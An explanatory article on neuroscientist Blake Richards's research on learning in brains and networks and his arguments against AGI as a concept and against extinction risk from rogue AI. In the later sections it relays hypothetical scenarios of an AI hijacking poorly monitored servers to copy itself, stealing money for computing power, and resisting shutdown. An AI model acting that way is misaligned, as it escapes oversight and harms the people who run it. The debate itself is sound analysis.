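# Blake Richards on AI extinction risk and the concept of AGI

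## Richards's career and his research on learning in brains and machines

Blake Richards is a neuroscientist and machine learning researcher at McGill University in Montreal and at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. In 2022 he argued that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for an AI that can do the wide range of mental tasks people can, is not a coherent concept. In 2023 he and three co-authors argued that a rogue superintelligence, meaning an AI that is generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task and outside their control, is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that this risk should not be a global priority.

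### Career

Richards earned a bachelor's degree in cognitive science and AI from the University of Toronto in 2004 and a doctorate in neuroscience from Oxford in 2010, according to the biography accompanying the Super Data Science Podcast's long interview about his research, *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards* (2023). After a postdoctoral fellowship at SickKids Hospital, he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2018, a post under Canada's national AI strategy. He is an associate professor of computer science and neurology at McGill. He calls Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, his former professor and mentor. Yoshua Bengio was scientific director of Mila when he and Richards published opposing articles on AI risk in 2023. Hinton and Bengio are both far more worried about extinction than Richards is.

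He is also a research scientist with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, according to Grabina (2026) in *Blake Richards wins Schmidt Sciences Polymaths Award*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of his co-authors on the extinction essay, founded the team. Richards's link to the company predates the essay, since a 2022 paper he co-wrote declares an engagement with Google DeepMind under the initials "R.B.", evidently his. These ties don't affect whether his arguments are sound, but they are relevant when weighing his opinion of the industry's risks.

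The award in Grabina's headline is worth up to $2.5 million over five years, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gave it to eight people worldwide in September 2026. Richards's award pays for a project called "A foundation model for human neurotypes". He wants to train AI models that combine brain scans, genomes and test scores with life histories, cultural background, writing and art, to place each person on a map of human minds instead of in a diagnostic category. The models will be tested on whether they can predict outcomes such as response to therapy in people whose data was not used in training. The project is a change of direction for Richards, who spent most of his earlier work looking for principles of learning that apply to all brains and to artificial networks.

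### Loss functions and the brain

That earlier work starts from how engineers build a learning system. Suppose someone wants a neural network to read handwritten digits. Nobody writes down rules for recognising a seven. The engineer picks an architecture (how many units, in what layers, with which connections) and a loss function, the quantity that training will make small, such as the share of digits the network gets wrong or a smoother stand-in for it. The remaining choice is a learning rule, which changes the strength, or "weight", of each connection after each example. The standard rule is gradient descent. It measures how the loss L would respond to a small change in each weight w and moves the weight the other way:

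Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The finished network may contain millions of weights that no one can interpret, yet these few choices account for how it came to do what it does.

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Richards and many co-authors, including Bengio, proposed describing the brain in the same terms. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) had already suggested that the brain optimizes cost functions (another name for loss functions) and that these differ between brain regions and change over development. Richards explained the appeal of this approach on the Super Data Science Podcast. A brain circuit has huge numbers of cells all doing slightly different things at once, and a cell-by-cell account of it may never make sense to a human reader, but researchers can still ask what the whole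 circuit was optimized for. He also thinks neuroscience has relied too heavily on tiny laboratory tasks, such as an animal choosing between two squares that dispense water at different rates, and that the resulting models are too simple to explain anything an animal does in the wild.

His best example of the method working is dopamine. An animal or program that wants reward over the long run cannot wait forever to find out how well a choice turned out. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, gets round this by checking each guess against the next one. If V is the reward expected from a situation onwards, r the reward that has just arrived and γ a discount on later rewards, the error in the guess is

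δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that dopamine cells in the midbrain fire in a pattern much like δ. Richards acknowledges that the match is probably inexact.

The framework is hard to test. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* that it is unclear whether the brain explicitly represents loss functions, and that experimenters cannot observe them if it does. With enough freedom to choose the loss function, researchers could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Testing the framework therefore requires cases where the loss function is known in advance, and Francioni's group built one.

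Richards uses the same vocabulary to describe AI. He regards a loss function as a norm in numerical form, and he defines intelligence in terms of norms.

### Credit assignment and backpropagation

His laboratory has worked mostly on the learning rule. When a large network makes an error, every connection has contributed a little, usually through other connections further along. The credit assignment problem is working out which connections or earlier actions deserve credit or blame.

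Backpropagation solves it in software with the chain rule of calculus. The network first runs forward and produces an answer, and the program compares the answer with the target. It then works backwards, giving each unit j a share of blame δⱼ (a different δ from the dopamine one):

δⱼ = f′(vⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

Here k runs over the units that j feeds, wₖⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to k, and f′(vⱼ) measures how sensitive unit j was to its input. The weight from unit i to unit j then changes by −η δⱼ eᵢ, where eᵢ is the activity of unit i. Calculating a separate change for every connection takes about as much computation as one extra pass through the network.

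Real neurons seem unable to do this, for several reasons. The backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, but synapses run one way and a cell cannot read the strength of synapses elsewhere (the "weight transport" problem). Software also runs the forward and backward passes at separate times, whereas a brain keeps receiving input while it learns. And each cell would have to carry two signals, its ordinary activity and its contribution to the error, without mixing them up.

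Richards nonetheless bets that the brain does something like gradient descent, if not backpropagation itself. He argues on mathematical grounds that a system that improves through small changes must be moving downhill on its loss. That is true but proves little, as he concedes, because a system that tried random changes and kept the good ones would also go downhill. His case therefore rests mainly on size. He argues that random trial becomes hopeless with a billion synapses, while gradient descent works better as networks grow. Human brains are large even though their size requires more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so whatever learning rule they use must scale well, and gradient descent is the only rule researchers have found that does. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that no other scalable rule remains to be found. Richards said in 2023 that experimental proof was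 still missing.

### Burstprop

His group's proposals for how cells might manage it rely on the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These neurons have a cell body at the bottom and a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches up to where signals from higher brain areas arrive. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) used this separation to keep teaching signals away from ordinary input. *Burst-dependent synaptic plasticity can coordinate learning in hierarchical circuits* (Payeur, Guerguiev and colleagues, including Richards, 2021) added a code for sending those signals on, in a model called burstprop. Richard Naud, a co-author, came up with the idea for the code, according to Zenke Lab's notice of the paper (2021).

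A clear account of the mechanism comes from a rival group at Bristol. Greedy, Pemberton and colleagues (2022), in *Single-phase deep learning in cortico-cortical networks*, count spikes less than 16 milliseconds apart as one burst, and call either a burst or a lone spike an "event". Input near the cell body sets how often events happen. Input to the apical dendrite sets what fraction of them are bursts. One spike train therefore carries two messages, and synapses can separate them: synapses that tire quickly pass on the event rate, while synapses that strengthen with rapid use respond to bursts. Event rates travel forward as the network's ordinary activity and burst rates travel back as the teaching signal. A synapse then changes according to

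change = learning rate × (burst fraction − baseline) × event rate of receiving cell × event rate of sending cell

Suppose a cell normally bursts in 20 per cent of its events. If feedback from above raises that to 30 per cent, the cell's recently active inputs grow stronger, and if feedback lowers it to 10 per cent, they weaken. The difference from the baseline corresponds to δⱼ with its sign reversed.

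Greedy and colleagues trained five-layer burstprop networks in simulation to recognise handwritten digits and got an error rate of 1.75 per cent, against 10.65 per cent for an earlier dendritic model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, burstprop's error rate was 24 per cent when its feedback connections mirrored the forward ones, close to the 23 per cent of an ordinary network. The rate rose to 41 per cent with random feedback connections, which are more biologically plausible. Much of burstprop's performance therefore still depends on the weight copying that made backpropagation biologically implausible.

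Burstprop also has a timing problem. It estimates its baseline from a running average of bursting, so it needs a period without the teaching signal before each period with it. The Bristol group gave it 7.2 seconds of input with learning switched off, then 0.8 seconds with the teaching signal on, and it learned a simple logic task. When the teaching signal was on throughout, the average drifted and learning failed. A brain would need some global switch to run such a schedule. The group's own variant removes that need by adding a second set of feedback connections that cancels the baseline.

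The nearest thing to a direct test in animals is an experiment by Francioni and colleagues. They picked two small groups of neurons in the cortex of each mouse and linked them to a display, so that activity in the first group turned a striped pattern towards a rewarded angle and activity in the second turned it away. Because the experimenters had defined the loss function themselves, they knew which cells reduced the error and which increased it. When the error was shrinking, dendrites in the first group were more active than their cell bodies would predict, and dendrites in the second group were less active than predicted. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. A single reward signal broadcast to all cells could not produce this pattern, which appeared in all six mice. When the team used light to activate inhibitory cells that quieten the dendrites, the signals disappeared and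 learning was impaired.

This is good evidence that cortical cells receive individual teaching signals in their dendrites, as burstprop and several of its relatives require. It is weaker evidence for burstprop in particular, because the team recorded calcium rather than bursts, the signals followed the change in the error rather than the error itself, and the inhibition also made the cells less active overall, which might disrupt learning by itself. Other work ties bursts to learning. In *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity* (2022), bursts combined with dopamine strengthened recently active synapses, though dopamine provided the evaluation and the bursts determined which cells it applied to. Greedy's group made a more specific prediction from its variant, that disabling the inhibitory cells that relay bursts downwards should block learning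 in the area below. Such a result would distinguish the burst models from rivals such as the one by Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, which assigns errors to a separate population of neurons.

### The NeuroAI white paper

Burstprop applies an idea from AI to neuroscience. Richards has also argued for using neuroscience to improve AI, most prominently in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), a white paper that was published in a journal in 2023. NeuroAI is research that uses AI to explain brains and findings about brains to improve AI. The paper's 27 authors include Bengio and Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning.

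Its central claim is that the circuits animals use for sensing and moving, which evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years, already provide adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations. On this view, abstract thought is a recent addition that rests on those circuits. Most of the work of building general AI could therefore be matching what a mouse does, with a much smaller step from there to a human.

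To measure progress, the group proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. To pass the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, must behave indistinguishably from the living one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would work up through the species that neuroscientists know best, from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates. For each species, they would put a realistic body with a skeleton and muscles into a physics simulator, let an AI controller run it, and compare its behaviour with recordings of real animals. Standardised tasks and open competitions would make results comparable between laboratories. The group wanted public money for a computing platform that researchers would share, as physicists share particle accelerators.

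Progress has not followed the expected order. Language models solved open problems in mathematics without first acquiring the skills of a mouse, so the sensorimotor route was at least not the only one. The diagnosis of what machines lacked has held up better. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which Richards also co-wrote, says that AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table".

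### Copying functions and copying biology

Richards does not think AI has to mimic the brain's low-level biology. In the Super Data Science Podcast interview, he said that at that level "we don't need the biomimicry at all", and that what matters is reproducing certain functions. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition, can recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, as the visual system can, but they use a different method. The attention mechanism in language models selects what to process, also by a method that no brain uses.

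In 2023, he gave episodic memory as an example of a function that language models still lacked. When people plan, they use this memory of particular events in their lives, including when and where they happened. He was sure that language models would need something similar to match humans across as wide a range of tasks, and equally sure that it need not copy the cells of the hippocampus, the brain region most involved.

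The 2026 paper, which came out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, argues that neuroscience still has something to offer AI. It accepts that scaling up today's methods may well bring further gains, but argues that scale alone is unlikely to make AI systems less clumsy in the physical world, let them keep learning after training, or reduce their heavy use of energy and data. It was written largely by people whose field would receive the funding, and many of its examples of neuroscience contributing to AI are decades old. In 2023, Richards himself cited data and scale as reasons to expect AI to keep improving across the board.

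The paper sets a stricter standard for memory than Richards did in the interview. Developers now let models search stored documents and give them context windows that hold millions of words, but Zador and colleagues class these as workarounds because they don't change the model's own knowledge. That objection is not decisive by the functional standard Richards used in the interview. A model that can look up what happened last Tuesday and plan accordingly has much of what he asked for, wherever the record is stored. But a system that has to get better at a job by doing it, as a physician does with each patient, needs more than a record.

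## The 2022 argument that AGI is not a coherent concept

Richards set out his objections to AGI in 2022 on *The Inside View*, Michaël Trazzi's podcast of interviews with AI researchers. He began with an argument he credited to LeCun, that a mathematical theorem rules out a learning algorithm that is best at everything. He then predicted that AI would remain a collection of specialised systems, and concluded that such systems would neither improve themselves in a runaway process nor learn to evade human control. The theorem is the only proven step in this argument, and it provides very little support for the conclusion.

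### The no free lunch theorem

The no free lunch theorem states that, averaged over all possible tasks, no learning algorithm beats any other. A small example shows why. Three objects each have a hidden label, yes or no. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. Rule A predicts that the third label will match the second, and rule B predicts that it will differ. There are eight possible labellings:

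| Labels | Rule A | Rule B | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
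| no, no, no | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If all eight possibilities are equally likely, both rules are right half the time. No other rule can do better, because any two labels the learner sees leave two possibilities, one ending in yes and one in no. The last column describes a world where all three labels tend to agree. In that world, rule A is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and rule B with probability 1/3.

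The theorem therefore applies to a world without patterns. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, compares the situation to guessing entries in a table that someone filled in by rolling dice, where seeing some entries doesn't help you guess the rest. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks this situation has basically nothing to do with inventing technology or carrying out plans in the real world.

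Richards did not make the mistake of using the theorem to dismiss worries about AGI, which AISafety.info, an introductory website, says some people have done. He told Trazzi that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones, and that "the set of tasks that we might actually care about" is a different matter. He also accepted that an AI as general as a human is possible, since humans exist, and he didn't rule out one that is somewhat more general. After those concessions, the theorem excludes only an AI that is good at every possible task, which hardly anyone is worried about.

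### General and universal

Byrnes thinks the problem is the word "general". In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), he distinguishes "general as in not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", from "general as in universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. He means the first sense when he says "AGI". He would accept another term, but he wants some name for an AI that could do every part of his job, because people need to discuss what happens when one arrives.

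LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had much the same dispute in December 2025. LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025). He said that humans only think they are general, and that they "suck" at chess, which shows how specialised they are. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and today's large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

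LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. This is a fair reply to Hassabis, whose standard is too easy to meet, since a program that tried every possible rule in turn would also learn anything computable if it could run for long enough. But it is no reply to Byrnes, who claims only that people can do a very wide range of things and that a machine could too.

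Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem to reject definitions that cover every computable task, including the "universal intelligence" of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up an agent's success over all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complicated ones, and unequal weights allowed rule A to win in the example above.

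Their survey of definitions is more damaging. Some people use "AGI" to mean an AI that can already do a range of tasks, and others mean one that can learn to do them. The range may be all tasks, all tasks humans can do, or, in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work". A system could be an AGI by one definition and fall well short by another. This ambiguity is a good reason to define the term before arguing about it, but each definition may still be coherent. The group's own proposed goal is an AI that can learn to outperform humans at any task they can do and to do useful tasks they can't, which is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI.

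### Transfer and the Gato paper

Richards doubted that one system would ever handle useful tasks as different as predicting protein structures, managing traffic, designing new materials and chatting about a grandmother's latest visit. He expected separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation. He acknowledged that he had no proof of this and relied on evidence about transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. Language models transferred impressively to other language tasks, but he had seen no convincing demonstration that they transferred to "anything you want".

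Richards's main example was Gato, a single network that DeepMind presented in 2022. It could hold a conversation, caption images, stack blocks with a robot arm and play Atari games. Richards said DeepMind's data showed better transfer from training within a domain than from training across all tasks.

The relevant experiment gave Gato new tasks and measured how quickly it learned them after different kinds of earlier training. It learned quickly when that training had included closely related tasks and slowly when it had not. On the one new Atari game, boxing, earlier training of any kind made it worse. These results support Richards. But one commenter on the interview said that training on related and unrelated data together almost always beat training on related data alone, while another reader of the paper found little or no benefit from the mixture. The safest conclusion is that relevant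 data helps most, which nobody disputes. The experiment doesn't show that breadth has to reduce skill.

Gato was also weak evidence of how good a generalist could become, because it learned its games and robot tasks largely by imitating specialist systems. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later agent, which began as a model that already understood text and images and was then trained to control robots, navigate, play video games and operate software. It beat or nearly matched several systems built for a single domain. In a simulated task where a robot had to pick up objects in unfamiliar surroundings, the agent succeeded 83 per cent of the time and outperformed a specialist that had trained on the simulator's exact state.

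Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited capacity will do better at protein folding if it doesn't also have to fold laundry, and that training on conflicting tasks can make a model worse at both. They point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. This argument is better than the one from the theorem, but it depends on how much capacity a system has. As a commenter on Richards's interview observed, an AI with twice the capacity could be expert in two fields instead of one. The group also allows that a single system could match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Many large language models already do this, and each is still one system to its user.

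By 2026, the separation Richards expected between AI for science and AI for conversation had largely disappeared. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. The same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the Gato paper and now co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that models were strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning kept getting more general. Specialist systems may still do better at particular jobs, so part of Richards's prediction could still prove correct.

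### Building the missing tool

Byrnes made another objection that would hold even if specialists always won. He suspected that Richards was picturing "a fancier version of GPT or AlphaFold", a system with a fixed set of skills. Byrnes was thinking of something more like a very capable person. If asked to fold proteins, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read the literature and start trying to invent it.

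He illustrated this with the mathematician John von Neumann. Given thirty years, a computing cluster and all the relevant papers, the young von Neumann might well build an excellent protein-folding system. With a robotics lab he might build a robot traffic guard, and with enough money a factory for new materials. Folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but designing and building a system for either takes similar skills. An AI with those skills could also copy itself, run faster than a person and train other AIs to supply talents it lacked.

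Richards had come close to this idea in the interview. He said that society as a whole is good at both art and science because it can call on different people for each, and that AI could in principle work the same way. He questioned how far anyone would call the result an AGI. Byrnes answered that he "absolutely 100%" would. By this point they disagreed mainly about the name, which doesn't affect what such a system could do.

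Current models are only partly like this. AI agents routinely find and use existing tools, but inventing new ones is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

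### Self-improvement and manipulation

Richards used specialisation to reject recursive self-improvement, a commonly proposed route to superintelligence in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. He argued that an AI that is excellent at coding may be poor at everything else, and that if it writes an even better coder, that system will also be good only at coding. The first AI might also write AIs that are good at other things, so AI could keep helping to improve AI, but he saw no reason to expect a "runaway train".

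That allowance for AIs "good at other things" is a large concession. If a coding system can produce one program that is good at chemistry and another that is good at engineering, the collection becomes more capable even though no single program does everything.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to the published interview excerpts that he agreed with nearly all of them and couldn't see why they should make anyone sceptical of existential risk. When another commenter added the passages on self-improvement, Shah granted that a better coder need not be better at anything else, but he rejected the conclusion. He had in mind a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output leads to more "people" (which can include AI workers), and more people lead to more ideas. This loop does not depend on coding skill carrying over to every other field. He also thought the case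 for risk did not depend on self-improvement, as long as AI becomes much more capable than humanity by some route.

The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks and had reached as much as 27 hours. Yet Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement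 a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (2026).

So far, Richards has been right that good coding would not by itself set off a runaway process, but his explanation looks wrong. In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, got the highest score yet on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Its lead was within the margin of error, but a model that was good only at coding would not have been near the top. Poor judgement about which ideas to pursue and whether they have worked seems to be holding automated research back.

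He applied the same reasoning to human control. A dangerous AI would have to know how to stop people from interfering with it, and he didn't expect a system that was "really good at programming" to be particularly good at manipulating people. Shah answered that it might not need that skill, because a coding AI could break into poorly monitored servers and run copies of itself there, and the copies could spend time learning and planning. It would have to know that people were watching and would object, which takes far less understanding than manipulating them.

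The separation between the two skills was doubtful even in 2022, when a commenter pointed out that language models already showed promise at both coding and persuasion. Their training text contains arguments, advertising and advice as well as software. Deceiving overseers for months is much harder than writing persuasively, so Richards could be right that it needs its own training. But he can't assume that a model will lack this skill just because it was built to write code.

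### "Weird silly behaviors"

Richards said he would consider that scale might be all AI needed if developers made models larger, without changing the architecture or the way they supplied data, and nobody could then find "weird behaviors" in them however hard they looked. Without such a result, he expected that the choice of training data would always matter and that new architectures would bring further jumps. Byrnes and Shah largely agreed with him about scaling.

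Nobody has run this test cleanly, because developers changed their training methods while making models larger. The odd failures also haven't gone away. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with first attempts and rated their own output above better human work.

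Richards offered the absence of silly mistakes as a way to settle whether scale was enough, but it would be a bad test of danger. Several commenters on the interview said that an AI could speed up research or even take over the world while still making occasional absurd errors. One added that people make absurd errors too, and nobody concludes that people are harmless. A model that fails the test may still be good enough at the few things that matter for causing harm.

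### The 2023 restatement

Richards returned to the subject on the Super Data Science Podcast in November 2023, this time starting from a definition of intelligence. He defined a norm as a standard for what is desired and what is not, and intelligence as the ability to adhere to a given norm. Different norms define different kinds of intelligence. Evolution gave animals norms connected with survival and reproduction, and humans also follow social norms, such as doing what a colleague or an organisation asks. The field of AI tries to build systems that can adhere to the sorts of norms that people can.

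Measuring intelligence in this sense requires a metric for each norm, such as the share of photographs that a system labels correctly. Richards thought such metrics often measure something real, and he accepted that a system gets closer to "something like" AGI as it improves on more of them. But he denied that any single quantity lay behind the scores, and said that AGI as a "unitary idea" doesn't exist.

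His forecast had changed more than his view of the concept. He now expected systems that were "broadly good" at most of the things people use to measure human intelligence, with the same system able to recognise images and write poetry. In 2022 he had predicted separate systems for separate domains. These predictions don't strictly contradict each other, since he had always allowed for human-level generality and most tests of human intelligence don't involve folding proteins or managing traffic. But his argument against runaway self-improvement relied on a system that was good at coding being poor at other things, so he needs a different argument if he expects the same system to be good at most of what people can do.

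### Many abilities and one score

Whether general intelligence is one thing is partly an empirical question. A single score would be useless if systems that did well on one metric tended to do badly on others, but it can be informative, even if it doesn't cover everything, when scores rise together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used in initial training. These correlations support talking about general ability, at least as a summary.

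The group, which includes Bengio, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and gives each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
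| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This definition is coherent and does not conflict with the no free lunch theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues object that human abilities are not truly general, but that concerns only the label. The total score is harder to defend because it depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises ordinary averaging because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5, for example, scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Its total would be zero under the geometric mean, another common average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root.

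Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They write that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. In practice, this is close to what Richards proposed in 2023. They also list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can do all of AI research without human input. Neither would need to be good at everything a well-educated adult can do.

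Hassabis defends the concept but does not think it describes today's models. A month after his exchange with LeCun, he told an audience at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). A single score can still leave out large differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but when Epoch hand-graded them in November 2026 on tasks from its own work, Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable.

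## The 2023 argument that extinction by rogue AI is very unlikely

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the signatories.

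Richards and Agüera y Arcas replied later that year in the magazine *Noema* with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written with the mathematician Guillaume Lajoie and the computer scientist Dhanya Sridhar, both at the Université de Montréal and Mila. In the first half of the essay, they draw mostly on ecology to assess whether a rogue superintelligence could plausibly wipe people out. The second half is about priorities.

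The group thought AI systems could accidentally kill millions of people, for instance if someone connected a flawed one to nuclear weapons. They also granted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible.

### The argument

The reasoning has five premises:

1. Greater intelligence is not what makes one species wipe out another.
2. A species that causes another's extinction does so by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or its niche (the resources and conditions it lives on and its role among other species).
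3. AI does none of these things at present.
4. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would recognise that it needed them and try to preserve them.
5. AI could become independent of people only through a long series of developments, each of which would give people a chance to notice and intervene. The essay calls these "checkpoints".

Richards explained the biology behind this argument on the Super Data Science Podcast. He said that many of his worried colleagues came from pure computer science and knew little about ecology. In his account, natural selection mostly favours species that find a niche complementing those of their neighbours. Two species fight for dominance only when they occupy the same niche, as an invasive species and a native one sometimes do. He argued that people and AI have complementary niches, since people mine the metals,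 make the chips and generate the power that AI depends on. He therefore expected mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species.

The authors conceded that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was "not an impossibility". They also accepted that a superintelligence could stop depending on people. If mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making, data-centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics connecting them all ran without people, it might decide that humans were "superfluous or a drain on resources" and kill them. The authors thought such an economy was unlikely to exist for the foreseeable future, so their conclusion depended on a forecast about automation as well as on ecology.

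### Intelligence, side effects and niches

The main evidence for the first premise comes from the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This change was probably one cause of a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

The example shows that a species can cause extinctions without being clever, but it is an odd reason to feel reassured. The plants destroyed the animals as a side effect of growing, without hunting them or trying to dominate them, and even though the animals had a different niche. That is close to what many people fear from an AI that pursues some large project with no interest in human welfare.

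People have wiped out species by turning their habitat into farmland, often without eating the same food or living in the same way. Intelligence mattered because it let people change the land on a scale that no other animal could. Richards and colleagues say they know of no nonhuman species that caused the extinction of a less intelligent one. That is what one would expect if small differences in intelligence rarely matter but a very large one does, because such a large gap has appeared only once.

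It is also doubtful that AI would stay in a separate niche. Byrnes had raised this a year earlier in *Response to Blake Richards*. He wrote that the human niche includes living on every continent, walking on the moon and inventing nuclear weapons, and that an AI able to do everything a person can could occupy it. He imagined an AI assigned to invent a better solar cell. It realises that it would work faster with more computing power, that computing power costs money, and that it could steal the money. The third premise is true of AI "as it stands", in the essay's words, but the dispute is about a superintelligence.

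### Does a superintelligence want to survive?

Richards's fourth premise depends on the AI's goal. On the podcast, he said that any AI "worth its salt" that adhered to the norm of survival and reproduction would seek to preserve the human species above all. An AI with a different aim might not put its own survival first, and might not care what happened to people once it had achieved that aim.

His own definition of intelligence makes this hard to avoid. If intelligence is the ability to adhere to a given norm, then more intelligence makes a system better at following the norm but doesn't help it choose a good one. Byrnes made the same point about loss functions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns to win at chess if its designers reward winning. With a different reward, the same program would become superhuman at suicide chess, where the object is to lose.

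Byrnes asked what would happen if Richards's field succeeded in explaining the brain's learning algorithms. Engineers could then build a machine that learned as well as a person, but it would have human-like friendliness only if it also had human-like loss functions, which he thinks correspond roughly to innate drives. Nobody knows which loss function would produce an AI that tries to bring about human flourishing, or even one that is definitely not trying to exterminate humanity.

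This is an argument from ignorance, and it doesn't show that an AI would be hostile. Almost no humans want to exterminate humanity, and Byrnes doubted that a much smarter person with ordinary social instincts would come to want it. But he thought researchers were neglecting the question of where those instincts come from, and he urged Richards to work on it.

The premise can be partly defended. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve much after someone switches it off. If it needs people to keep the power on, it also has a reason to keep them alive. But for the same reason, it has a motive to prevent people from switching it off, and it has this reason to keep them alive only while it needs them.

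### "Dumb" AI and Dr. Strangelove

Richards said that the possibility of superintelligence, which is part of what frightens Hinton and Bengio, makes him more confident. He argued that a superintelligent system would work out that cooperation was in its interest. He regards people's destruction of the ecosystems they depend on as "human stupidity, not human intelligence".

Richards is more afraid of "dumb AI systems" that fail to work out what is good for them and do something catastrophic by mistake. His example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which automatically sets off a nuclear holocaust if anyone attacks Russia. The world ends because nobody can make an exception to the machine's one simple rule.

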